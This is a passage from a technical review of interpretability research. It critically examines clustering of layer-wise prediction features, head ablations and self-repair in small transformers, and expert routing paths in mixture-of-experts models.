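Kerce trained two language models on grade-school teaching texts rather than applying the 163-measurement vector to an existing model. Both have 6 layers with 6 heads each and carry a vector of 384 numbers for each token. They use gated heads and a residual stream split into two parts, $x = x_t + x_e$. The token stream $x_t$ holds the token's starting vector and stays frozen. The contextual stream $x_e$ starts at zero and receives everything the layers write.

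Kerce argues that freezing the token stream leaves the model less room for hidden backup computation. The equations in the paper's appendix don't bear this out. If attention and feed-forward blocks read the sum $x_t + x_e$ and $x_t$ never changes, then

$$x^{\ell+1} = x_t + x_e^{\ell} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell} = x^{\ell} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

where $a^{\ell}$ and $m^{\ell}$ are the outputs of attention and the feed-forward block. This is the update of an ordinary transformer, which also keeps the starting vector in its running total. The companion paper by Kerce and Fox (2026), *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, describes a design in which freezing does restrict the model, because heads take their value vectors from the token stream alone. A head can then pass on only what it computes from a word's starting vector. The appendix may simply have left this rule out.

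Kerce and Fox also measured how such designs affect the error on held-out text, in models with 23 to 29 million parameters. Splitting the stream and freezing the token part raised the error from 2.58 to 2.66, about 3%. In a separate comparison, adding gates raised it from 1.80 to 1.88. They mention a prediction loss at every layer as an option but did not use one in their main experiments.

That loss is the only planned difference between Kerce's two models. The control learns only from the error of its final prediction. The supervised model also learns from the errors of the predictions read out at every earlier layer:

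$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{(5)} + 0.1 \sum_{\ell=0}^{4} \frac{\ell+1}{6}\, \mathcal{L}^{(\ell)}$$

The five extra terms have a total weight of only 0.25, compared with 1 for the final term, and layer 0 has a weight of about 0.017. Kerce expected even these small weights to make each layer do distinct work.

### Ten groups of predictions

Kerce computed the vector for 10,000 predictions in each model, on the same texts, and grouped them with k-means into 10 clusters. The depth at which predictions settled differed clearly between the models:

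| Depth at which the prediction settled | Supervised model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–1 | 26% | 5% |
| Layers 2–4 | 48% | 53% |
| Layers 5–6 | 26% | 42% |

Kerce takes the first row as evidence that the control delays decisions the supervised model makes early. But the difference may arise only because the supervised model's early layers are easier to read. The extra loss trains those layers to give sensible predictions through the model's output step. The control's layers get no such training, and Belrose and colleagues found with GPT-Neo and BLOOM that a plain lens can give poor readings of layers without it.

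*SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model in four modules, each trained to predict the next token. The modules' predictions matched the final one 71% to 75% of the time. In a normally trained model of the same size, predictions read from intermediate layers through the final output step matched it only 16% to 51% of the time. The comparison with Kerce's models is loose, since Yin and colleagues also stopped training signals from passing between modules and gave each module a small prediction head. But training for readability could produce a gap like the one between 26% and 5%. Fitting a tuned lens to the control would help to separate the two explanations. If the control's share of early predictions then rose towards 26%, much of the difference would come from the readout.

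Kerce described the clusters by inspecting 15 varied examples from each. In the supervised model, one cluster contained section headings and openings of tutorials, which settled early. Another contained pronouns and the nouns they refer to, which settled late and had strong attention from heads that track entities. A third contained ambiguous continuations with low confidence. The control's clusters looked more alike. These descriptions are hypotheses, since they come from reading only a few examples.

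### The comparison with raw activations

Kerce's main evidence that the clusters reflect processing rather than vocabulary is a comparison with raw activations. Clustering the layer 5 activations directly gave groups that were each dominated by one type of token, such as punctuation or verbs. The adjusted Rand index between these groups and the clusters from the 163-number vectors was 0.008, almost exactly what chance would produce.

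The score of 0.008 shows that the joint vector did not reproduce the raw clusters, but it doesn't show that the new clusters mean anything, since random groups would score the same. Running k-means twice on the joint vectors, with different starting centres or on different halves of the data, would test whether the new clusters are stable. If the two runs agreed strongly, the low score would be more informative.

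The score also doesn't show whether the clusters track word type, because the raw clusters only partly match it. Kerce could have computed the index against word types directly. There is some reason to expect a link. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four larger models and found that function words and punctuation usually became the leading prediction at earlier layers than nouns, verbs and adjectives. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. A vector that records no words can therefore still separate "the" from "volcano" by the depth at which each prediction settles.

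Kerce describes the baseline's raw activations as vectors of 768 numbers but doesn't explain why, when the models are only 384 wide. If each vector holds the token stream and the contextual stream side by side, half of it is the token's starting vector, and clusters based on word type would be expected.

Position can also affect the measurements, even though the vector contains no position numbers. The entropy of a head's attention can't exceed the logarithm of the number of earlier tokens. That limit is $\ln 4 = 1.39$ in the "Lima" example and above 6 near the end of a 512-token text. Heads that spread their attention widely therefore have higher entropy later in a text. Kerce's vector reduces the influence of vocabulary and position but doesn't fully meet the first two rules.

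### How much each block counts

Attention accounts for 144 of the 163 numbers, so it may dominate the distances between vectors. Suppose Kerce standardised every number to have variance 1. For two predictions drawn at random, each number then adds 2 to the expected squared distance, so a block's share is simply its share of the numbers:

$$\frac{\text{expected squared distance from block } b}{\text{total}} = \frac{2 d_b}{2 \sum_j d_j} = \frac{d_b}{163}$$

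where $d_b$ is the size of block $b$. The 144 attention numbers supply 88% of the total. This may overstate their role a little. The description of the vector suggests that the measurements of the last layer always go into the slots of layer 5, which leaves 60 slots at zero for every prediction. Slots that never vary add nothing to distances.

| Block | Numbers | Share | Numbers that vary | Share of those |
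|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 17 | 10% | 17 | 17% |
| Stability | 2 | 1% | 2 | 2% |
| Head activation | 72 | 44% | 42 | 41% |
| Head entropy | 72 | 44% | 42 | 41% |

Attention still supplies about 82%, and the layer-by-layer probabilities about a sixth. Kerce mentions standardising only for a longer version of the vector, so the 10 clusters may come from unscaled numbers. In that case, the probabilities probably count for even less, because a number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, while $k^*$ ranges over several layers and entropies can be much larger than 1.

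Dividing each standardised block by $\sqrt{d_b}$ would give all four blocks the same weight. That is also a choice, since there is no particular reason to give two stability numbers as much total weight as 72 attention numbers. Other projects avoid part of the problem, for example by reducing the logit lens to a sum of entropies over layers or describing tokens only by how each attention head responds.

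A more informative test would leave out one group of measurements and cluster again. If clusters from the attention measurements alone matched the joint clusters almost perfectly, the vocabulary readings would be adding little. Kerce compared the joint vector with raw activations but not with either readout alone, so the experiment doesn't show that combining them helped.

### Finding clusters by density

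The longer version of the vector has 455 numbers. For each head, it keeps the five largest gated weights instead of one, still without their positions, and it adds four numbers for how far back attention reaches. Kerce computed this vector for 50,453 tokens, standardised the values and compressed each vector to 30 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The 30 numbers kept 73.9% of the variance. Kerce then clustered the compressed vectors with HDBSCAN.

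HDBSCAN looks for regions where points lie close together and, unlike k-means, can leave points out of every cluster. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, describe the method in terms of a modified distance. The core distance $c_k(x)$ of a point is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, so it is small in crowded regions. The distance between two points becomes

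$$d_{\text{reach}}(x, y) = \max\{c_k(x),\; c_k(y),\; d(x, y)\}$$

If two points are 1 apart but one of them has a core distance of 3, HDBSCAN treats them as 3 apart. This keeps stray points from joining groups too early. It then links points in order of this distance, which produces a tree of groups within groups. It ignores any branch with fewer points than a chosen minimum, and keeps the non-overlapping groups that persist over the widest range of densities. Points outside these groups count as noise.

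Kerce set the minimum cluster size to 10 and $k$ to 1 to find as many clusters as possible. With $k = 1$, the correction has no effect, because a point's distance to its nearest neighbour can't be larger than its distance to any other point, and so $d_{\text{reach}}$ always equals the ordinary distance. The links are then the same as in single linkage, an older method that McInnes and Healy say lets stray points merge clusters too early.

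The result was 555 clusters covering 46% of the tokens, with the remaining 27,222 left unassigned. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to the standard software, hdbscan, advises lowering $k$ when too many points are unassigned, but Kerce had already set it to 1. Kerce calls the unassigned tokens transitional, but they could also mean that most predictions don't fall into distinct modes, at least in this representation.

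The 23,231 assigned tokens formed clusters with 42 members on average. The largest had 4,953, or 21% of assigned tokens, and Kerce thinks it may be a catch-all for varied cases. With a minimum size of 10 in a set of 50,000, some small clusters could arise by chance. Shuffling each measurement across tokens and clustering again would show how many.

### Clusters sorted by depth

In most of the 555 clusters, all or nearly all predictions settled at the same depth. Kerce presents this as a finding about how the model organises its processing. Clusters at depth 0 held set phrases and punctuation in dialogue. One cluster at depth 1 held connecting words such as "But", and clusters at greater depths held tokens that depend more on context.

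The layout of the vector could produce much of this separation on its own. Suppose a second prediction has the same attention readings at its settling layer as the one in the "Lima" example (0.42, 0.08, 0.94 and 0), but settles at a different layer. Its values go into different slots, so none of them line up. The squared distance from those slots is

$$2\,(0.42^2 + 0.08^2 + 0.94^2) = 2.13$$

even though the readings are identical. It would be 2.13 whether the second prediction settled one layer away or four. The slots thus treat depth as a set of unrelated categories, which is what Kerce's third rule was meant to avoid. The single number $k^*$ does follow the rule, but it is one number among many. In the 455-number version, 216 numbers depend on the settling layer in this way. If the slots for the last layer work as described above, only 275 numbers vary at all, so almost four-fifths of them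 help to separate predictions by depth.

Clusters with a single depth are therefore weak evidence that the model has a distinct mode for each depth. Kerce could test this by putting the six heads' values in the same six slots regardless of the settling layer, perhaps sorted by size because head numbers have no common meaning across layers. If the clusters still separated by depth, the evidence would be more convincing.

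A separate problem is that the paper lists four clusters at depth 6, including the one with 4,953 tokens, although $k^*$ as defined can't exceed 5. The model has layers 0 to 5, and the last layer always agrees with itself, so every prediction stabilises by layer 5. The appendix reserves the value 6 for predictions that never stabilise, which can't occur under this definition.

A note on the software suggests an explanation. Trajectories use the final prediction as their target only when the correct next token is not supplied. If $k^*$ follows the same rule, a depth of 6 means that the model's final prediction was wrong. Kerce describes these clusters as tokens that need the model's full depth, but they would instead be tokens the model predicted incorrectly. They would also have no settling layer to fill its slots in the vector, so they might group together because they share a long row of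 zeros. The difference between 26% and 42% in the last row of the depth table would partly reflect how often each model is wrong. This is an inference from the appendix, and the code may work differently.

### Switching off heads

Kerce also ran ablations, setting the outputs of chosen heads to zero and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer. Kerce picked the heads by their attention patterns. A pair of "entity heads" attends to mentions of people and things, and a pair of "anchor heads" attends to grammatical markers. The three tasks were keeping a word's capitalisation, matching a pronoun to a gendered noun, and Winograd schemas, in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes knowledge of the world.

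| Task (number of cases) | Heads set to zero | Supervised model | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation (8) | Entity | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
| Gender (16) | Anchor | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Winograd (50) | Entity | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

Kerce concludes that training with a loss at every layer produces ablation effects 5 to 23 times larger than the control's. The ratio of 23 is poorly supported because it divides two Winograd effects whose 95% intervals both include zero. The interval runs from −0.38% to 3.12% for the supervised model and from −0.12% to 0.23% for the control.

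The capitalisation result is based on eight cases, and the paper gives two values for it. A heat map of the same ablations shows −2.7% for the supervised model and −0.7% for the control, a ratio of about 4. The larger figures may be relative changes and the smaller ones percentage points. Kerce also gradually scaled the entity heads from zero to 1.5 times their normal strength. Capitalisation changed smoothly in both models, and the range of change was about four times wider in the supervised model. This is better evidence of control than a single ablation, though it presumably uses the same eight cases.

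The heat map also includes an effect that doesn't fit the overall claim. Zeroing the entity heads in the control lowered the probability of the correct answer on the gender task by 3.3%, more than any effect the map shows for the supervised model. Kerce interprets this as tangled processing, in which heads affect tasks they should have nothing to do with. But it also means that the control is not generally insensitive to ablation. The experiments zeroed heads with the same numbers in both models. There is no reason to expect the same head number to do the same job in two separately trained models, so the control's gender head may be a different one.

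The spread of the Winograd results is stronger evidence. Changes in individual cases had a standard deviation of 6.32 percentage points in the supervised model and 0.63 in the control. The heads clearly affected some predictions much more in the supervised model, even though gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The reason is less clear, because a model that starts with higher probabilities for the answers also has more room for change.

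None of these ablations tests whether the clusters are more than patterns in the measurements. Kerce says that the features predict which tokens will be sensitive to ablation, but the experiments compare three tasks, not predictions inside and outside a cluster. A direct test would zero the entity heads and check whether predictions in the cluster with strong entity-head attention worsen more than others that settle at the same depth.

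### Did the control repair itself?

Kerce explains the control's small effects by self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for an ablated component. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied one form of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. It compared each attention layer's direct effect, which is what the layer's output adds to the answer's logit, with its total effect, which is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. Without self-repair, one would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

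In one example, ablating attention layer 18 led attention layer 20 to contribute more to the same answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which usually lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They define

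$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found such repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Possibly 30% of it came from the final normalisation, because removing a head's output tends to shorten the residual vector, and normalisation then scales up whatever remains. Setting the output to zero, as Kerce did, can make this effect particularly strong. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, normalisation scaled up the remaining vector every time after zeroing and 91% of the time after Rushing and Nanda swapped in the head's output from other text.

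Self-repair is a less natural explanation for Kerce's control, because all the ablated heads are in the last layer. Only that layer's feed-forward block and the final normalisation come after them, so no later head can compensate for them. These two steps may still do so, or the heads may have contributed little before ablation. Kerce could distinguish these explanations by measuring each head's direct effect before ablating it. A large direct effect with a small total effect would indicate repair, while small values for both would mean that the head was unimportant for the task.

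More recent work questions whether models react to ablation at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were already pushing the other way before anyone removed anything. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They set these neurons to values between their normal activation and their activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, then measured how much other units contributed to the verdict. The contribution of a unit $r$ was close to a straight line:

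$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda = 1$ is the normal activation, $\lambda = -1$ is the opposite one, and $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the neurons. A unit with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the neurons' signal in normal operation. Weakening that signal therefore makes the unit appear to compensate for the loss. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well.

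*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. It reports that in five of seven model families, each layer partly cancels what the previous one wrote, even without ablation. This happens mostly in the first two-thirds of the model.

The account by Ahmad and colleagues also makes it harder to compare ablations across models. Setting an activation to zero corresponds to a value of $\lambda$ that nobody chose. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, the midpoint is 2, and

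$$\lambda(0) = \frac{2 \times (2 - 0)}{1 - 3} = -2$$

Zeroing it on the true statement therefore sets it well past the value that means "false". If the two activations were 3 and −3, zero would be exactly neutral. Kerce zeroed heads in two separately trained models, so part of the difference in effects may come from how far zero lies from each head's usual output. But Ahmad and colleagues studied only one kind of question at a single answer position, and their results may not extend to the heads in Kerce's models.

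Kerce does not claim that the results extend to larger models or other architectures. The stated limits are that the models are small, the training text is simple, there is no direct comparison with sparse autoencoders, and the control already differs from a standard transformer. Kerce and Fox add that such orderly teaching text probably makes interpretable structure easier to learn than ordinary web text would. Kerce also warns that training at every layer may make a model less robust if it does remove backup processing.

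## Expert choices joined across layers

Kerce combined two different readouts, but researchers can also combine the same readout across layers by listing the experts that a token visits in successive layers. In April 2026, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey argued in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that this list is much more informative than a single layer's choice. They wrote that single experts are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things, while tokens that follow the same path through several layers have a common function.

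### The part of the state that a router can use

Since a router scores experts by dot products, it can't respond to any part of the state at right angles to all the experts' vectors. If those vectors are the rows of a matrix $R$, the scores for a state $h$ are $s = Rh$. Ye and colleagues separate the invisible part from the rest with a singular value decomposition, $R = U\Sigma V^\top$, which gives perpendicular unit directions (the columns of $V$) that span the rows of $R$:

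$$h^{\text{vis}} = VV^\top h, \qquad h^{\text{blind}} = h - h^{\text{vis}}, \qquad R\,h^{\text{blind}} = 0$$

Suppose a state has only two numbers and the router has two experts, with the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6). Both vectors lie on one line, so $V$ has the single column (0.8, 0.6). For the state (5, 0), the scores are 4 and −4. The visible part is 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.2, 2.4), and the invisible part is (1.8, −2.4). A second token with the state (1.4, 4.8) has the same visible part and therefore the same scores, although its invisible part points the opposite way. The router sends both tokens to the same expert, which can still process them differently because it receives the whole state.

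The visible part can still include a component that never affects which expert is chosen. If the two vectors were (1, 1) and (0, 1), they would span the whole plane, so the entire state would count as visible. But the scores for a state $(a, b)$ would be $a + b$ and $b$, so the first expert would win whenever $a$ is positive, whatever $b$ is. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, remove this component by subtracting the average expert vector from each row of $R$. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, this leaves at most 31 directions, or about 1% of the state's 2,880 dimensions.

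Ye and colleagues applied their split to six models and trained probes on each part to predict a token's top-ranked expert. The visible part predicted the current layer's expert about 99% of the time, as expected, but the next layer's expert only about 35% of the time. The invisible part predicted the next layer's expert 65% to 75% of the time. The researchers infer that the routing signal rotates from layer to layer, and that each layer's experts turn invisible content into the next layer's signal. However, the invisible part also predicted the current layer's expert about 67% of the time, even though it can't affect that choice. The two parts evidently share a lot of information, and a probe on the invisible part can use far more dimensions.

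Labzin and colleagues avoid the difference in size by comparing the visible part with an equally small subspace found by principal component analysis. Across four models, the visible part was harder to predict from one layer to the next, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.37 to 0.54, compared with 0.79 to 0.86 for the other subspace. So the routing signal does change faster than the dominant part of the state.

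Much of that change is regular, though. Each router has its own coordinates, so Labzin and colleagues first rotated the layers' coordinates to match each other as closely as possible on the same tokens. A single linear map, used for every step between neighbouring layers, then reached an $R^2$ of 0.39 to 0.71, which was 79% to 90% of what a separate map for each step achieved. Each expert choice is therefore partly predictable from the previous ones, so a path holds less information than the same number of independent choices would.

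### Paths through nine layers

An expert path is the tuple of top-ranked experts that a token meets in a band of layers. For layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, it is

$$(e_8, e_9, \dots, e_{16})$$

where $e_\ell$ is the expert with the highest score in layer $\ell$. With 32 experts per layer, there are $32^9$ possible paths, or about 35 trillion. Ye and colleagues chose these layers because the visible part carried the least information there about a token's identity, language and position.

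Ye and colleagues recorded the paths of about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish web text and grouped the tokens with identical paths. One group contained "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents 海外 and 境外. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", 血脂 (blood lipids) and the Spanish "grasa" (fat). A third, of brand names, included Adidas, McDonald and 联想 (Lenovo). They describe these as representative of thousands of groups, but don't report how many tokens shared a path with any other token.

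Their quantitative test replaces exact paths with clusters, because the invisible part has no path of its own. They used k-means to sort tokens into 32 clusters in each layer, separately for the visible part, the invisible part and the full state. They then grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters in all nine layers, sampled 100 groups of each kind, and discarded the roughly 5% that an automated rater found uninterpretable. Among ten tokens from a group, they counted the different vocabulary entries:

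| Part of the state | Different entries among ten tokens |
|---|---|
| Visible to the router | 4.3 |
| Invisible to the router | 1.1 |
| Full state | 1.4 |

Groups from the invisible part were mostly repetitions of one word. The full state did little better, presumably because the invisible part makes up most of it.

This is good evidence that the visible part discards word identity, as a description of processing must, but weaker evidence that the router is the reason. Any projection onto 32 directions loses detail, so some of this variety could come simply from the subspace being small. Repeating the test with 32 random directions would show how much.

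The test also doesn't show that nine layers are better than one. Nine layers with 32 clusters each can produce many more groups than a single layer, and smaller groups are usually more uniform, whatever defines them. A fairer comparison would divide the visible part of one layer into as many groups as the nine layers produce.

Paths can also separate different uses of one token. Ye and colleagues traced 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, in texts that other language models had written for the purpose. Some colons introduced a list, some separated hours from minutes ("09:30"), and some marked the type of a variable in code ("a: int"). In their plot, the three uses form visibly different bundles of paths. The differences must come from context, but it isn't clear which part of the context matters. Time separators follow a digit, and type annotations occur in code, so the paths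 may reflect the previous token or the kind of document rather than the colon's function. Tracing colons that introduce lists inside code comments would help to separate these explanations.

Two other papers found a similar dependence on context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, placed "apple" in an everyday text and in a text about coding. The experts chosen in gpt-oss-20b were largely the same in the first layer but overlapped less in later layers. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, compared "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", using a small model of their own that runs four experts at each routing step. The two uses of "bank" shared one expert at two of the steps (14% overlap) and two experts at another (33%).

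### What a single expert does

The case for paths depends partly on how hard it is to interpret single experts, which researchers disagree about. Herbst and colleagues see an expert as a coherent module with one narrow job. If they are right, a one-sentence label should predict where an expert is active. They asked a language model to label each expert based on 20 passages in which the expert added especially large vectors to the residual stream, and the tokens decoded from those vectors with the logit lens. A second model used the label to distinguish 10 passages where the expert was active from 10 where other experts were active. The F1 score was above 0.8 for most experts in the three models they tested.

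Herbst and colleagues also checked whether the labels held for new sentences. For one OLMoE expert, they used "We need to address the elephant in the room", where the expert should run at "the" and favour "room". In most such cases, the labelled expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word in its layer. With sentences written for other experts, it didn't run at all in 80% of cases. The second result is more informative because OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so a place among the top eight shows little more than that the expert ran. The test measures attribution, and they did not ablate the experts.

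In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that an expert instead serves a collection of narrow, largely unrelated features. They give two reasons to expect this. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering. Training also often penalises uneven use of experts, so when a batch of text covers only a few topics, the router has to spread each topic over many experts.

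If an expert had a single domain, the features that best predict its use should resemble one another. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 most predictive sparse-autoencoder features for each expert, generated a description of each one, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, one expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average. A single domain would give 1, and random assignment would give about

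$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

The result supports their account, although both reference points are rough. Medicine could cover several of the 50 clusters, such as anatomy and diseases, so a true medical expert need not score 1. The figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size, and unequal clusters would lower it, bringing it closer to the measured value.

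Lasy and colleagues then used these features to write descriptions of experts and compared them with labels from Herbst and colleagues' method. Their test used 15 passages in which an expert ran and 85 in which it didn't. The table gives mean F1 scores.

| Way of predicting when an expert runs | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
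| Label from Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Description from *RouterInterp* | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Some of the drop from above 0.8 comes from the test itself. With 10 positive and 10 negative passages, always answering yes gives an F1 of 0.67. The choice of passages also matters, because Herbst and colleagues used passages where the expert had its largest effects, while Lasy and colleagues sampled more widely from the passages where it ran. An expert could have one recognisable job when its output is large and many other jobs the rest of the time, in which case both groups would be describing something real. Lasy and colleagues similarly point out that experts that favour one language, for which they cite *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), may do more than help process that language. Even the better descriptions leave much of the routing unexplained, with an F1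 of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b.

Ternovtsii and Bilak tested what individual experts do by blocking them. Each of the 8,192 experts in their model reads one direction of the state and writes one direction. By their count, about 15% of the experts had one clear topic and 65% were moderately polysemantic. Blocking an expert associated with time words lowered the probability of those words by 34% on suitable prompts, and blocking one associated with places lowered the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking experts for numbers and for connectives such as "Moreover" had almost no effect, because the model rarely used them on the test prompts.

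Blocking random experts had no effect either, but that is a weak control. Only 4 of the 1,024 experts in a layer run at each step, so a random one is almost never in use. The results show that single experts can have specific causal roles in a model designed to keep them simple. They are much weaker evidence about the larger experts of gpt-oss-20b.

Wang and colleagues question whether specialisation is a property of experts at all. Because the router is a linear map, states that lie close together must get similar scores:

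$$\|Rh_i - Rh_j\| \le \|R\|\,\|h_i - h_j\|$$

where $\|R\|$ is the largest factor by which $R$ can stretch a vector. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version that takes account of the directions in which states actually vary. On this view, an expert may seem to specialise in medicine simply because the states of medical tokens lie close together. The account predicts that similar states get similar scores, and they did in all five models tested. The converse doesn't hold. The states (5, 0) and (1.4, 4.8) in the earlier example are far apart but get the same scores, and many distant pairs in the real models also got similar ones.

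Wang and colleagues also found that routing often doesn't follow topic as people would expect. They ran three mixture-of-experts models on solutions to 30 competition maths questions, written by 60 other models. Solutions to the same question by different writers shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than one writer's solutions to different questions did. In its late layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to read an exam question and a passage about Wimbledon, but the patterns diverged once it began to answer the question. These figures describe whole texts, so they don't rule out coherent paths for single tokens, but they suggest that a path could depend on writing style or on whether the model is reading or generating.

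The geometric account is compatible with the other two because it explains why routing has structure but not what that structure is. The arrangement of states could produce narrow modules or unions of unrelated features.

If experts are unions of features, paths could be coherent because the experts along a path have few topics in common. Suppose each expert covers 11 of 50 topics, independently of the experts in other layers. By chance, experts from two layers would share $50 \times (11/50)^2 \approx 2.4$ topics on average, and experts from three layers about 0.5. The experts chosen for a token all cover its topic, so experts from three layers would share little besides that topic. Real layers aren't independent, so a path would probably need more than three to narrow the topics this far. Lasy and colleagues also suggest that paths may be easier to interpret than single experts, though they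 didn't test this.

### How many paths tokens take

Paths can group tokens only if enough tokens share them. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) report that tokens concentrate on a small fraction of the possible paths. They trained a model with 16 experts in each of 24 layers, which allows about $10^{29}$ paths. They then recorded the top-ranked expert in each layer for 7.18 million tokens and found 6,263,708 distinct paths.

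This is a tiny fraction of $10^{29}$, as it would be for any sample of 7 million tokens, but it is very large compared with the size of the sample. There were only about 916,000 more tokens than paths, so at most 916,000 paths can have had two or more tokens, and at least 74% of the tokens must have had a path to themselves. The entropy of the paths was also high, at 22.2 bits, close to the 22.8 bits it would have reached if no two tokens had shared a path.

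Gu and colleagues show that some common paths each process mostly one kind of token, such as punctuation, people's names, words for time, or verbs like "said" and "explained". These are largely classes of words, unlike the cross-language groups that Ye and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Gu and colleagues' paths start at the first layer, while Ye and colleagues' paths start at layer 8. Li and colleagues found that the first layers of OLMoE choose experts largely by the token's starting vector, which depends only on the word.

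Gu and colleagues then tried to increase the concentration by making each block of four consecutive layers share one router. The number of distinct paths fell to 5.1 million, and the model predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 12.29 instead of 12.91.

They also trained a model with shared routers for 5,000 steps, 1.25% of the full run, and listed its most frequent paths. They then continued training with only some of these paths allowed. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 46.2% with 10 paths, 48.2% with 100 and 48.9% with 500, compared with 48.7% without the restriction. A small model can evidently learn to do without almost all of its paths. This suggests that many distinct paths are interchangeable, and that grouping tokens only when their paths match exactly separates tokens that belong together. An unrestricted model doesn't necessarily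 have only 500 ways of processing tokens, though, because the restricted models adapted during training.

### A way of processing or a kind of meaning

Most of the groups that Ye and colleagues show look like categories of meaning. For example, one path groups Adidas with McDonald, which are both brands but not cases of the same operation. A computational mode should include tokens from different categories, such as "Lima" and "yen". The paths for the colon are closer to computational modes, because the colon's uses differ in function. But those uses also call for different continuations, such as the name of a type or two digits, and the paths may reflect that.

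A path describes processing in the sense that it names the blocks of weights that ran. But two tokens can follow the same path and undergo different computations if an expert does different things for different inputs. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens with similar content or tokens that need similar transformations. Comparing pairs of tokens could help decide this. If paths reflect operations, copying a name and copying a number should produce more similar paths than copying a name and recalling the same name from memory.

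A stronger test would be to force tokens onto another group's path and see whether the predictions change accordingly. Ye and colleagues didn't do this. Their split proves which part of the state can affect the choice of experts, but it doesn't prove that the path causes the prediction.

A path also leaves out most of the routing, because it includes only the top-ranked expert in each layer and gpt-oss-20b runs four. In the invented "Lima" example, the top expert at layer 14 had a gate weight of 0.48, so the other three had more than half the total weight. Over nine layers, a path can hold at most 45 bits, while the full sets of four can hold about 136. Two tokens get the same path if their top experts match in every layer, even if all their other experts differ. Swapping the top two experts changes the path, even though the same four experts run.

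Small score changes can also alter an exact path when experts are nearly tied. Labzin and colleagues prove that the chosen experts stay the same if every score moves by less than half the gap between the last expert chosen and the first one rejected. For a path, the relevant gap is between the top two experts. In the "Lima" example, their scores were 2.4 and 1.9, so shifts below 0.25 would not change which expert ranks first. With a gap of 0.02, shifts of just over 0.01 could change the path.

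Such small differences add up over layers. If two nearly identical tokens had the same top expert 95% of the time in each layer, independently, they would follow the same path through nine layers only $0.95^9 \approx 63\%$ of the time. Counting how many experts two tokens share in each layer would be less sensitive to such ties and would use all four experts. But it would give a degree of similarity instead of groups, so researchers would again have to choose a clustering method.

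## Concept readings recovered from expert routing

Ye and colleagues interpreted expert paths by looking at the tokens that followed them. In *Beyond the Trace*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start with the meanings instead. They reduce a vocabulary readout, the Jacobian lens, to 64 named readings, called J64, and then estimate those readings from expert routing. Most of their results describe whole runs, but some describe stretches of 256 tokens or single tokens. A run is one sampled attempt at a question, including all the reasoning the model writes.

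### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing at every layer. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead estimates how later layers transform the state. A small change to the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ shifts the final state at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of these sensitivities, and the lens uses its average over positions and texts:

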